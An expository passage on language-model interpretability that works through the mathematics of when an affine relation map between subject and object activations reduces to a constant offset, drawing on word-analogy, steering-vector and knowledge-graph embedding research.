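# When an affine relation map in a language model reduces to a constant offset

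## Relations as maps between activation vectors

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris", and it does as well with Italy and Rome or Japan and Tokyo. The model represents everything between the text and the probabilities as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so whatever links countries to capitals inside it must be some regularity among vectors. Researchers have described that regularity either as a single vector that can be added to any country's vector to get its capital's, or as a matrix that turns each country's vector into its capital's. An affine map multiplies by a matrix and then adds a vector, so it covers both descriptions, and under some conditions it has the same effect as adding a single vector.

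### From text to vectors and back

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table supplies a starting vector, the embedding, for each token. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block computes a vector for every token position and adds it to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

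Layers only add to the residual stream, so it has the same number of coordinates, d, at every layer. It therefore makes sense to subtract a vector at one layer from a vector at another. Elhage and colleagues put d in the hundreds for small models and up to the tens of thousands for large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a d of 4,096.

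The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, so information about "France" can reach the position of "is", where the model makes its prediction, only through attention. An attention block has several heads. At each position, every head computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at the current position. Therefore, only the vector at the last position can depend on the whole input.

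To predict the next token, the model takes the vector at the last position after the final layer, rescales it (layer normalization), and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. "Decoding" a vector means applying these last steps to it. Any vector of length d can be decoded, including one computed by a shortcut, so researchers can compare a shortcut with the full model by decoding both results and checking whether the same token scores highest.

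### Subject, relation and object

A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" has a subject (France), a relation (country to capital) and an object (Paris). *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) represents the subject and the object with one vector each. The subject vector s is taken from the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, at an intermediate layer. By that layer, the model has added a good deal of information to the token's embedding. In the paper's example, the vector for Miles Davis already encodes both that he played the trumpet and where he was born, whichever the prompt later asks about. The object vector o is taken from the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the first token of the object.

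So o represents Paris in that it decodes to "Paris". It is not the vector the model would have at the word "Paris" if the word were already in the text. Other choices of layer and position are possible, but we have to make some such choice before we can define a map from s to o.

### One vector for each relation

The idea of a single vector per relation became well known through work on an earlier kind of model, which gives each word one vector regardless of the sentence around it. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took word vectors from a recurrent neural network and proposed that all pairs of words in a given relation are "related by the same constant offset". That is, o = s + v, with one v for the whole relation.

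Their test used analogy questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". They computed

y = x_b − x_a + x_c

where x_a is the vector of word a, and so on. They then searched the vocabulary for the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with y. The first two terms estimate v from a single pair, and the third applies it to a new subject. On 8,000 questions about English word forms (good is to better as rough is to what?), their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, where guessing would succeed in a small fraction of a percent of cases. The rate varied a lot with the kind of word: 62% for verbs, 29% for nouns and 24% for adjectives.

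In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for Spain from the vector for Madrid and adding the vector for France gives a result closer to the vector for Paris than to any other word vector. They also projected the vectors of countries and capitals onto a plane to show that the model had learned the relation without being taught what a capital is.

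This scoring is more lenient than the definition of a constant offset. The computed vector only has to land nearer to Paris than to any other candidate word, and Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three words of the question from the search. The answer could therefore count as correct even if the offset from France to Paris differed a fair amount from the offset from Spain to Madrid. A good analogy score supports the claim that the offsets are similar, but finding out how similar they are requires comparing the offsets directly.

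### One matrix for each relation

The older matrix proposal comes from *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000), which represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Applying a relation to a concept means multiplying the concept's vector s by the relation's matrix W. The answer is the concept whose vector o is nearest to the product, so o ≈ Ws.

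Their simplest example is arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, where counting wraps round after 9. The digits lie in order around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so the relation "add 3" is a rotation by 108 degrees. It moves 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. One matrix works for all ten digits, but it moves them in different directions. The steps from 0 to 3 and from 5 to 8 have equal length and opposite directions, so adding a single vector to every digit could not reproduce the relation on this circle.

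Paccanaro and Hinton's procedure learned the digits' vectors and the matrices together from examples. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, it completed all 90 correctly. It also did well on family trees. When they withheld both facts identifying the aunts of a boy named Colin, it still found the two aunts from the rest of the tree.

Each relation needs its own matrix, and the number of entries in that matrix is the square of the vectors' length. Matrices with more entries take more examples to determine. In a later experiment with two-dimensional vectors, one fact was enough to place a new number correctly, whereas a new relation usually took four facts, or six if everything else was held fixed. For a real family tree, which needed more dimensions, learning a new matrix took a very large number of facts.

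Another difference from a language model is that Paccanaro and Hinton could shape the vectors to suit the matrices. Someone studying a trained transformer has to take its vectors as given and test whether any simple map fits them.

### The affine map

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, label the two pictures additive and multiplicative. The form that Hernandez and colleagues applied to transformers combines them:

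R(s) = Ws + b

Here W is a d × d matrix and b is a vector of length d. Each relation has its own W and b, which are the same for every subject. The map reduces to the matrix of Paccanaro and Hinton when b is zero, and to the constant offset of Mikolov and colleagues, with v = b, when W is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged.

Where would such a map come from in a transformer, whose actual computation is far from affine? Call that computation F. It takes the subject vector s to the object vector o, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Attention weights, the feed-forward blocks and layer normalization all make F non-linear. But F is differentiable, so near any one subject a simpler function approximates it. Take France as the starting point and call its subject vector s₀. The Jacobian of F at s₀ is the matrix of derivatives: the entry in row i and column j is the rate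 at which coordinate i of the output changes with coordinate j of the input. Let W be that matrix. The first-order Taylor expansion of F around s₀ is then

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

and multiplying out gives

F(s) ≈ Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀.

In words: start from the model's output for France, then correct it for the difference between the new country and France.

The algebra alone is not evidence about language models, because the expansion assumes only that F is differentiable, as Xia and Kalita point out. It is guaranteed to be accurate only near s₀, and the vectors for Italy and Japan may not be near the one for France. The hypothesis about language models is that one W and one b work for the whole relation. Hernandez and colleagues estimated W and b by averaging over a few examples and called the resulting map a linear relational embedding (LRE), after Paccanaro and Hinton. They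 then measured its faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the affine map gives the same top next token as the full model.

Faithfulness varies widely between relations. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that it was 87.5% for country to capital and 7.5% for person to father on OLMo-3-7B. When faithfulness is this low, the affine map's W poorly describes how the model gets from subject to object, so there is little point in asking whether the map reduces to something simpler.

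### The offset under an affine map

Suppose that an affine map does fit. The offset for one pair is the object vector minus the subject vector, and one line of algebra gives it:

o − s = Ws + b − s = (W − I)s + b

The right-hand side still contains the subject vector s, so under an affine map the offset normally differs between subjects.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, W leaves the first coordinate unchanged and halves the second, and b is (1, 0). The map sends France's vector from (2, 4) to (3, 2), an offset of (1, −2). It sends Japan's from (2, −2) to (3, −1), an offset of (1, 1), so the same map moves the two countries in different directions. Italy's vector goes from (5, 4) to (6, 2), which is the same offset as France's. Someone who looked only at France and Italy would therefore find a constant offset, even though W is not the identity matrix.

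A constant offset is also easy to confuse with a constant output. With a constant offset, the map preserves the differences between countries, so Paris differs from Rome by the same vector as France from Italy. If W were zero, the map would send every country to the same vector b, and the offset b − s would vary exactly as much as the countries do. Nearly constant outputs can also arise in practice. Rohweder and colleagues split the affine map into a shared anchor, which is the model's average output over the example subjects, and a term that depends on the subject. They write that unless one scales up the second term, the anchor dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

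Algebra determines when the dependence on the subject vanishes, and the answer involves both W and the set of subjects, as the example suggests. Finding out how often this happens in real models requires measurement. An affine map and a constant offset are separate properties, so evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) defines them separately in its theory of next-token predictors. Its counterpart of the constant offset is a looser condition, which requires difference vectors to be parallel but allows one to be several times as long as another.

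### What turns on the answer

A constant offset is much smaller than a full affine map. With d at 4,096, as in Gaperon, the offset has 4,096 entries, while the matrix W alone has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million. One can also store the offset and add it to any country's vector without recalculating it.

A constant offset is also much easier to estimate than a full affine map. If the offset is constant, one pair is enough to find it, and further pairs only average out noise. Determining every entry of W and b from pairs alone requires d + 1 non-redundant pairs, which is 4,097 for Gaperon, but there are only about 200 countries to form pairs from. The Jacobian method needs fewer pairs because it also uses the model's derivatives, but it requires access to the model's internals and much more computation than a subtraction.

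An affine map is harder to reverse than a constant offset, which can be subtracted. To edit a subject vector so that the model predicts a different object, Hernandez and colleagues had to invert the map's matrix W. The inverse can amplify small errors along directions that W nearly flattens, so they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions.

All of this works only if the offset is constant, or close enough to constant for the purpose. If the true offsets vary, using their average will move some countries by the wrong vector. Whether this changes the model's top token depends on how large the error is and how close the competing capitals are.

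## The conditions under which an affine map is a constant offset

Under an affine relation map, the offset for a subject s is (W − I)s + b. Take another subject of the same relation, s', and subtract its offset from that of s. The vector b cancels, which leaves

(W − I)(s − s').

Two subjects s and s' have the same offset exactly when (W − I)(s − s') = 0. A relation therefore has a constant offset if and only if this equation holds for every pair of its subjects. Equivalently, W(s − s') = s − s' for every pair, which means the map preserves the differences between subjects.

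### What the condition leaves open

W = I satisfies the condition for any set of subjects, but W only has to act as the identity on the space spanned by the differences between subject vectors. With n subjects, that space has at most n − 1 dimensions, because every difference is a combination of the differences from one reference subject. For 200 countries and vectors of length 4,096, it has at most 199 dimensions. W can stretch, rotate or erase components in the remaining 3,897 or more dimensions without affecting whether the offset is constant.

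An offset that is constant across a small set of subjects may not be constant for others. Eight countries have at most seven independent differences, and a ninth may differ from them in a direction that W changes, as Japan did from France and Italy in the earlier two-dimensional example. The condition also requires W to keep different subjects distinct, so a relation that sends several subjects to one object vector cannot satisfy it.

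When the condition holds, the shared offset is

v = (W − I)s̄ + b,

where s̄ is the mean of the subject vectors. This is also the mean object vector minus the mean subject vector. It equals b only if W leaves s̄ unchanged, as it does when W = I or s̄ = 0. In the example, W halved the second coordinate and the mean of France and Italy was (3.5, 4), so (W − I)s̄ = (0, −2). Their shared offset was (1, −2), although b was (1, 0). Someone who has fitted an affine map and wants to replace it with a translation should therefore add v to the subject vectors, and not the fitted b.

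The matrix can even supply the whole offset. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, looked for matrices that could replace a translation with no added vector at all, using embeddings that give each word one vector. For each relation, Ethayarajh averaged the offsets of the known word pairs to get v, added v to 2,000 randomly chosen word vectors, and computed the matrix A that best maps the original vectors to the shifted ones. Working through the least-squares formula gives

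A = I + vμᵀM⁻¹,

where μ is the mean of the sampled vectors x and M is the mean of xxᵀ. A word x therefore moves by v times the number μᵀM⁻¹x. It always moves along the line of v, but some words move further than others.

On 14 categories of analogy, this matrix gave the right word 79.8% of the time on average, and adding v did so 78.2% of the time. An orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate and reflect, reached 76.1%. These scores are too close for analogy accuracy to show whether a relation is a translation or a matrix. The offset can also be nearly constant when b = 0.

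### Measuring the departure from a constant offset

In a trained model, (W − I)(s − s') is rarely exactly zero, so a test needs some measure of its size. The size of W − I itself is a poor measure because it includes directions in which the subjects never differ. Suppose W reverses one of 4,096 orthogonal directions and leaves the others unchanged. The Frobenius norm of W − I (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is then only about 3% of the norm of I. But if the subjects differ only along the reversed direction, a constant offset gives every difference between their outputs the wrong sign.

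A better measure weights each direction by how much the subjects vary along it. Let Σ be the subject covariance, the average of (s − s̄)(s − s̄)ᵀ over the subjects. The single vector that fits the offsets best, in the sense of least squares, is their mean v. After adding v, the error that remains for subject s is (W − I)(s − s̄). Its average squared length is tr((W − I)Σ(W − I)ᵀ), where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The average squared distance of the object vectors from their own mean is tr(WΣWᵀ). Dividing one by the other gives the share of object variance that a translation misses:

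ρ = tr((W − I)Σ(W − I)ᵀ) / tr(WΣWᵀ)

A constant offset has ρ = 0, provided the subjects are not all identical. At ρ = 1, the best translation does no better than predicting the mean capital vector for every country, and above 1 it does worse. The square root of ρ is the ratio of the typical error to the typical distance of an object from the mean object, so ρ = 0.01 means the errors are about a tenth of that distance.

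### Four matrices and the same four subjects

In this example, the subjects are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and b = (3, 1). The mean subject is zero, and Σ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5. The table shows ρ and the singular values for four choices of W. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches vectors along a certain set of perpendicular directions.

| W | Effect on subject differences | Singular values | ρ |
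|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1I | Lengthens them by 10% | 1.1 and 1.1 | 0.008 |
| 0.5I | Halves them | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| diag(1, 0) | Keeps the first coordinate and erases the second | 1 and 0 | 0.25 |
| Quarter turn | Rotates them by 90 degrees | 1 and 1 | 2 |

For diag(1, 0), for example, the translation's error equals the subjects' variance in the second coordinate, 0.5. The objects vary only in the first coordinate, with variance 2, so ρ = 0.5/2 = 0.25.

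Only 1.1I is near-identity here. The quarter turn has the same singular values as the identity matrix, but a translation fits it worst of all. Its offsets for the four subjects are (1, 3), (5, −1), (2, 0) and (4, 2). A flat spectrum, meaning singular values that are all alike, shows that W stretches vectors equally in every direction, but W can still change where they point. For a rotation of the plane by an angle θ, ρ is 2(1 − cos θ) whatever the subjects, which gives 0.27 at 30 degrees and 1 at 60 degrees.

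A map with an uneven spectrum can also be a constant offset on the subjects. If the only subjects were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), diag(1, 0) would leave their difference unchanged, and ρ would be 0.

The average offset is (3, 1) for all four matrices because the mean subject is zero. The average alone therefore cannot establish whether the pairs share an offset, which depends on how far the individual offsets lie from the average.

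### Scaling every direction by the same factor

The matrix 0.5I has ρ = 1, which suggests that a translation is useless. In one respect this is too harsh. When W = cI, the offset (c − 1)s + b varies from subject to subject unless c = 1. But for c other than zero, the object vector can also be written as

o = cs + b = c(s + b/c).

If c is positive, o points in the same direction as s + b/c and differs from it only in length. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the layer normalization before the token prediction removes such differences of scale. The model therefore makes the same predictions from o as from s + b/c, so for prediction the relation is a translation by b/c.

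The mean offset generally differs from that translation. With c = 0.5 in the example, b/c is (6, 2), while the mean of o − s is (3, 1). For the subject (−2, 0), the true object vector is 0.5 × (−2, 0) + (3, 1) = (2, 1). Adding (6, 2) to the subject gives (4, 2), which is parallel to (2, 1), but adding (3, 1) gives (1, 1), which points about 18 degrees away and could decode to a different token. In general, the mean offset differs from b/c by (c − 1)/c times the mean object vector, so the two are equal only if c = 1 or the mean object vector is zero.

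It is easy to allow for this by fitting a scaled translation cs + v, which has only one more number than a constant offset. The least-squares choice is c = tr(WΣ)/tr(Σ), and the share of object variance that the scaled translation then misses is

1 − tr(WΣ)² / (tr(Σ) tr(WΣWᵀ)).

This is 0 for 1.1I and 0.5I. For diag(1, 0) it is 0.2, only slightly below the 0.25 for a plain translation. For the quarter turn it is 1, because the best c is zero and the fitted map then does not depend on the subject. So a large ρ can come from a difference of scale, as with 0.5I, or from a change in the directions of the subject differences, as with the quarter turn. A translation can still give the right predictions only when the difference is one of scale.

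### Constant output and constant offset

The scaled translation cs + v has a constant offset when c = 1 and a constant output when c = 0. The measure ρ is undefined for a constant output because the objects have no variance to explain. As W approaches zero, ρ grows without limit, reaching 81 at W = 0.1I.

A definition of linearity can include maps whose output is constant. Marconato and colleagues mention prompts that instruct the model to reply "42" whatever came before. If the model's output vector is the same every time, an affine map with W = 0 describes it perfectly, even though no relation between subject and object is involved. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) had to exclude a similar case in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*. They look for a matrix that sends the joined vectors of every related pair to zero. The all-zero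 matrix does this for any relation, so they also require the matrix to send unrelated pairs to points at least a distance of 1 from zero.

A constant output can also score fairly well. Hernandez and colleagues multiplied their estimated W by a factor β and recorded how faithfulness changed. At β = 0, where the map returns b for every subject, it still gave GPT-J's own top token 17% of the time on average across relations. The best average was 59%, at a β of about 2.25. A map that predicts the right token for some subjects may therefore do so partly because those subjects share an answer, so a constant offset should beat the constant output before anyone credits it with representing the relation.

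### The condition as a regression

So far W has been given. It can also come from a regression of object vectors on subject vectors, and the condition then takes a form that needs no matrix at all. Write Cov(o, s) for the average of (o − ō)(s − s̄)ᵀ, where ō is the mean object vector. If Σ is invertible, the least-squares matrix is

W = Cov(o, s)Σ⁻¹.

Since o is the sum of s and o − s, Cov(o, s) equals Σ + Cov(o − s, s). Substituting this gives

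W = I + Cov(o − s, s)Σ⁻¹.

The least-squares W is the identity exactly when every coordinate of the offset o − s is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the subject s. When there are fewer subjects than dimensions, as with countries, the subject covariance Σ has no inverse and many matrices fit equally well. Zero correlation then means that all of these matrices leave the differences between subjects unchanged.

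When the relation is not affine, the offset can be uncorrelated with the subject without being constant. Suppose that one-dimensional subjects at −1, 0 and 1 have offsets 1, 0 and 1. The offsets differ, but they are uncorrelated with the subject, so the best-fitting slope is exactly 1 and no affine map predicts these objects better than a translation does. The total variance of the offsets is the sum of tr((W − I)Σ(W − I)ᵀ), which replacing the identity with W would remove, and the variance that even the best affine map leaves unexplained. In this example, all the variance is unexplained. A translation can therefore fit badly even when ρ is zero, and someone who finds widely scattered offsets should check whether the affine map leaves the same scatter.

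Statisticians face the same choice in one dimension when they analyse clinical trials that measure each patient before and after treatment. As *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* explains, they can regress the later measurement on the earlier one and on the treatment, which is called analysis of covariance. This estimates the coefficient of the earlier measurement, and corresponds to a W that the data determine. Analysing the change between the measurements fixes that coefficient at 1, which corresponds to W = I. Analysing the later measurement alone fixes it at 0, which corresponds to W = 0.

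If both measurements have the same variance and their correlation is r, the change has 2(1 − r) times the variance of the later measurement. Subtracting the earlier measurement therefore reduces the variance only if r is above 0.5. The formula is the same as the one for rotations, with r in place of cos θ. Estimating the earlier measurement's coefficient instead of fixing it at 1 avoids this problem. *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* notes that, whatever the correlation, this never gives a less precise estimate of the treatment effect than ignoring the earlier measurement.

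According to the medical paper *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, Oldham recognized in 1962 that a change is correlated with its starting value even when the two measurements are unrelated, because the starting value is subtracted to compute the change. If the measurements have equal variances, the correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71. A strong correlation between o − s and s thus counts against a constant offset, but it is not evidence that the offset depends on the subject in a meaningful way, because random object vectors would produce it too.

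### When the true map is curved

The condition (W − I)(s − s') = 0 is exact if the relation map is affine. The model's actual computation F is not affine, and its Jacobian J(s) changes from one subject to the next, so finding that J is close to the identity at a few subjects does not show that the offset is constant.

To get the change in F between two subjects s₁ and s₂, one has to add up the effect of the Jacobian along the whole path between them. On a straight path, the difference between their offsets is

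∫₀¹ [J(s₁ + t(s₂ − s₁)) − I](s₂ − s₁) dt.

The offsets are equal when this integral is zero, that is, when the average Jacobian along the path maps s₂ − s₁ to itself. The values of J at the two endpoints contribute negligibly to that average.

In one dimension, let the subjects be the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let

F(s) = 2s − sin(2πs)/(2π) + v.

F is not a translation, even though its Jacobian matches that of a translation at every subject. It sends 0, 1 and 2 to v, 2 + v and 4 + v, so the offsets are v, 1 + v and 2 + v. The slope of F is 2 − cos(2πs), which is 1 at every subject but rises to 3 between the whole numbers and averages 2.

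The opposite can happen too. The function

F(s) = s + sin(2πs)/(2π) + v

has slope 2 at every whole number, yet it moves all of them by exactly v. An identity Jacobian at the sampled points is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for a constant offset.

Averaging the Jacobian over subjects does not help in either example, because the Jacobian is the same at every subject. For averaging to work, Hernandez and colleagues assume that the model's computation is Ws + b plus an error that depends on s, and that both the error and its derivative average to zero over the subjects. In the example with slope 1, the affine part has slope 2 and the error is −sin(2πs)/(2π). This error is zero at every subject, but its derivative is −1, so the averaged Jacobian is 1 instead of 2. Xia and Kalita, who also use the mean Jacobian, therefore treat success on unseen objects as the sign that a linear map exists.

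Layer normalization gives a reason to expect a Jacobian that differs from the identity. The model normalizes s before s contributes to the output, so it largely discards the length of s. If F ignored length altogether, moving slightly from s towards 2s would not change the output of F. J(s) would then map s to zero, so it could not be the identity matrix. The subjects might still share an offset, because the condition concerns the differences between subjects, not the direction of any single subject.

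Hernandez and colleagues used the line integral to check the size of their estimated W and found that W understated the true change between subjects. To check for a constant offset, it is enough to run the model on both subjects and subtract s from o for each. This gives exactly the same answer as the integral and does not depend on how F behaves at points between the two subjects, which may not correspond to any text.

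### Matching two groups of vectors

A theorem from research on steering seems to give translations a special standing among affine maps. Steering means changing a model's activation vectors while it runs in order to change its behaviour. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) considered affine maps that give a source group of vectors, such as those for toxic text, the same mean as a target group, such as those for non-toxic text. They proved that the map that changes the source vectors least, in average squared distance, is a translation by the difference between the two means.

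The measure ρ makes it easy to see why. Let the source group have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and let the target group have mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂. Any affine map that matches the means changes a source vector h by

(W − I)(h − μ₁) + (μ₂ − μ₁).

The average squared length of this change is tr((W − I)Σ₁(W − I)ᵀ) plus the squared length of μ₂ − μ₁. W affects only the trace, which is the numerator of ρ. The trace cannot be negative, and it is zero when W = I.

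Singh and colleagues derive the equation WΣ₁ = Σ₁ in their proof. This is the condition from the start of the section, with the source vectors as subjects, because the columns of Σ₁ span exactly the directions in which those vectors differ. If the vectors do not differ in every direction, W can be any matrix of the form I + X(I − P), where P projects onto the directions in which they do differ and X is any matrix. The paper gives I + (I − P)X, which does not satisfy the equation in general.

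A translation leaves the covariance of the source group as it was. Singh and colleagues therefore also asked for the least-change affine map that matches both the means and the covariances. If both covariances have full rank, its matrix is

W = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

This is the identity if and only if Σ₁ = Σ₂. In that case a translation also matches the covariances. Otherwise, matching them requires a matrix.

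Their experiments suggest that the difference can matter in practice. In one, they applied the maps to vectors for short biographies of men, to make these vectors resemble those for biographies of women, and then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized a profession. With vectors from Llama-2-7B, the gap was 0.143 without intervention, 0.139 after the translation and 0.085 after matching the covariances too. With GPT-2, the translation reduced the gap from 0.168 to 0.094, and matching the covariances too reduced it to 0.070. In another experiment, on American English dialects, the two maps reduced bias about equally.

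The matrix can also harm the model's text prediction more than the translation does. To reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Large, Singh and colleagues normally changed only the vectors that lay closer to the toxic mean. When they changed all vectors instead, the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) on Wikipedia rose from 22.6 to 54.0 with the matrix, but only to 23.65 with the translation.

None of this shows that individual pairs share an offset, because the theorem concerns two groups of vectors and does not use which target belongs to which source. Consider subjects at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let the relation be a counterclockwise quarter turn followed by adding (3, 1). The corresponding objects are (3, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 1). As a group, these are the four subjects shifted by (3, 1), so that translation reproduces the objects' whole distribution, including its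 mean and covariance. But it sends every subject to the wrong object. For example, it sends (1, 0) to (4, 1) instead of (3, 2).

In the same example, both the identity and the quarter turn satisfy the constraints of equal means and covariances, so these constraints do not determine the matrix. *Representation Surgery* remarks in an appendix that they fully specify the solution, but the least-change requirement is also needed to select the identity. In a study of a relation, that requirement would be an assumption about how the model pairs subjects with objects, which can be tested against the pairs themselves.

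Other constraints lead to other least-change maps. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) derives maps that replace one concept with another, such as horses with motorcycles. The transformed vectors must have the same covariance with the label "horse" as the original vectors had with "motorcycle". For one pair of concepts, the resulting matrix is the identity plus a rank-one correction, so how far a vector moves depends on the vector. The identity appears because the objective penalizes any departure from it.

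In the pairs that researchers have examined, the average difference has often poorly represented the individual differences. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour. The two prompts in each pair contained the same question, but one ended with an answer that showed the behaviour and the other with an answer that did not. They averaged the differences between the activation vectors over 250 pairs and added the average to the activations of Llama-2-7B Chat on new questions. This made the behaviour more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

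The individual differences pointed in much the same direction as their average in the sets where steering worked best, but were scattered in the sets where it worked worst, with some at right angles to the average. The follow-up *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that the mean cosine similarity between the individual differences and their average predicts how well steering works. Cosine similarity does not measure length, so the offsets could still differ in length even if the mean similarity were 1.

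## Relations that no constant offset can represent

For some relations, a list of subject-object pairs is enough to rule out a constant offset, without computing a Jacobian or fitting a vector. The equation o = s + v restricts which subjects can share an object and how the objects lie relative to one another. Researchers studying knowledge-graph embeddings worked out many of these restrictions. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. An embedding method learns a vector for every item, so that a simple operation maps the subject's vector to the object's. TransE, a method from 2013, does this by adding one vector per relation.

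### Shared objects and multiple objects

Spain and Mexico have the same official language. If adding the same offset v to their vectors s and s' gives the same object vector o, then s + v = o and s' + v = o, so s = s', and the model must give Spain and Mexico the same vector. *Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (2015) derives this result and also shows that, under a constant offset, all the objects of a single subject must have the same vector. The abstract of *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, had already listed such relations among those that TransE handles badly.

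When the subject vectors differ, s + v and s' + v are as far apart as s and s', so at least one of them misses o by half that distance or more. This may still be close enough to pick the right object. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) tested TransE after training it on facts from the database Freebase. For many-to-one relations, TransE ranked the correct object among the top ten 96.4% of the time. Unlike a probe of a finished model, TransE can move subjects that share an object close together during training, and the correct object can still rank highly despite the remaining error. When predicting the subject from the object, TransE ranked the correct subject among the top ten 56.7% of the time.

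An affine map can give both countries the same object if W(s − s') = 0. But W(s − s') must not be zero for countries that speak different languages.

In a language model, these arguments apply to vectors, not words. The model may produce different object vectors for Spain and Mexico that both decode to "Spanish". A constant offset could then give the right token for both if the difference between their subject vectors hardly affects the scores of the candidate languages.

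An affine map does not help when one subject has several objects, because it returns only one vector per subject. Switzerland has several official languages, and if each has its own object vector, the least-squares fit maps Switzerland toward their average. The problem is less visible if o is the vector from which the model predicts the next token, because each prompt then has only one o, which can give several languages a high probability. However, a faithfulness score depends only on the most probable one.

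Nedumpozhimana and colleagues apply a more permissive test to joined vectors. It amounts to Ls + Ro = 0, with separate matrices for subject and object, so R can map two objects of the same subject to the same vector. But suppose the relation pairs "banana" with both "yellow" and "green", and "grass" with "green" only. The equation holds for both banana pairs only if R maps yellow and green to the same vector. Since it also holds for grass and green, it must then hold for grass and yellow, which the relation does not pair.

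Their measurements fit this argument. On a scale where unrelated pairs score at least 1 and related pairs should score zero, the average error was about 0.33 for antonyms and above 1 for part and whole, a many-to-many relation, in all three models they tested. It was zero for word-form relations, which are one-to-one. That zero is weak evidence of structure in the models, because when the subject vectors are linearly independent, suitable matrices exist for any one-to-one list, even if the vectors are random. Linear independence was possible here, since the lists had one or two hundred pairs and the vectors had at least 300 coordinates.

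### Opposites and cycles

"Big" and "small" are opposites of each other. If each word has one vector and a constant offset v takes a word to its opposite, adding v twice must lead back to the start, so 2v = 0. Then v is zero, and the two words have the same vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for antonyms and extends it to the days of the week, where 7v = 0. The same argument gives 12v = 0 for the months. The shortest cycle has length one, as when Singapore is its own capital or "put" is its own past tense.

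For the months, the mean offset is also zero, because the same twelve vectors serve as both subjects and objects. The best-fitting translation therefore leaves every month where it is. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026) report that the months form a circle in language models. They attribute this to how often two months occur together in text, which depends only on the interval between them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, 2026) derive the same circle from the symmetry of a twelve-step cycle.

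On such a circle, "next month" is a rotation by 30 degrees, which an affine map represents exactly. The formula for rotations gives ρ = 0.27, so the best translation leaves only 27% of the object variance unexplained. Despite this fairly low ρ, the translation maps every month to itself, predicting for example that January follows January, so it is wrong for all twelve months.

For opposites, W can be a reflection. Let the vector for "big" be t + p and the vector for "small" be t − p, where t stands for the topic of size and p for a polarity that all such pairs share. A matrix that reverses p and leaves the topic vectors unchanged swaps the words in every pair. The offset is −2p for "big" and +2p for "small". If a list contains only big → small, hot → cold and tall → short, every offset is −2p and the relation looks like a translation. Adding the reversed pairs introduces offsets of +2p,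 so no constant offset fits the whole list.

Sun and colleagues designed RotatE partly to handle symmetric relations, to which TransE has to assign a zero vector. RotatE treats each vector as a list of points in the plane and rotates every point by an angle that depends on the relation. For a symmetric relation, each angle must be 0 or 180 degrees. The angles for "similar to" took these values after training on WN18, a set of facts about words. On WN18, RotatE ranked the correct answer first 94.4% of the time. TransE did so only 11.3% of the time, although it ranked the correct answer in the top ten 94.3% of the time. We would expect this pattern if a zero offset crowds related words together, but the TransE figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

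A rotation, like a translation, maps different subjects to different points, so it cannot send two of them to the same object. On the many-to-one relations in Freebase, RotatE scored 96.1% from subject to object and 60.2% in the other direction, about the same as TransE.

The argument from 2v = 0 assumes that a word has the same vector as subject and as object. If the two vectors come from different layers or positions, we can only subtract one equation from the other, which gives

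o_small − o_big = s_big − s_small.

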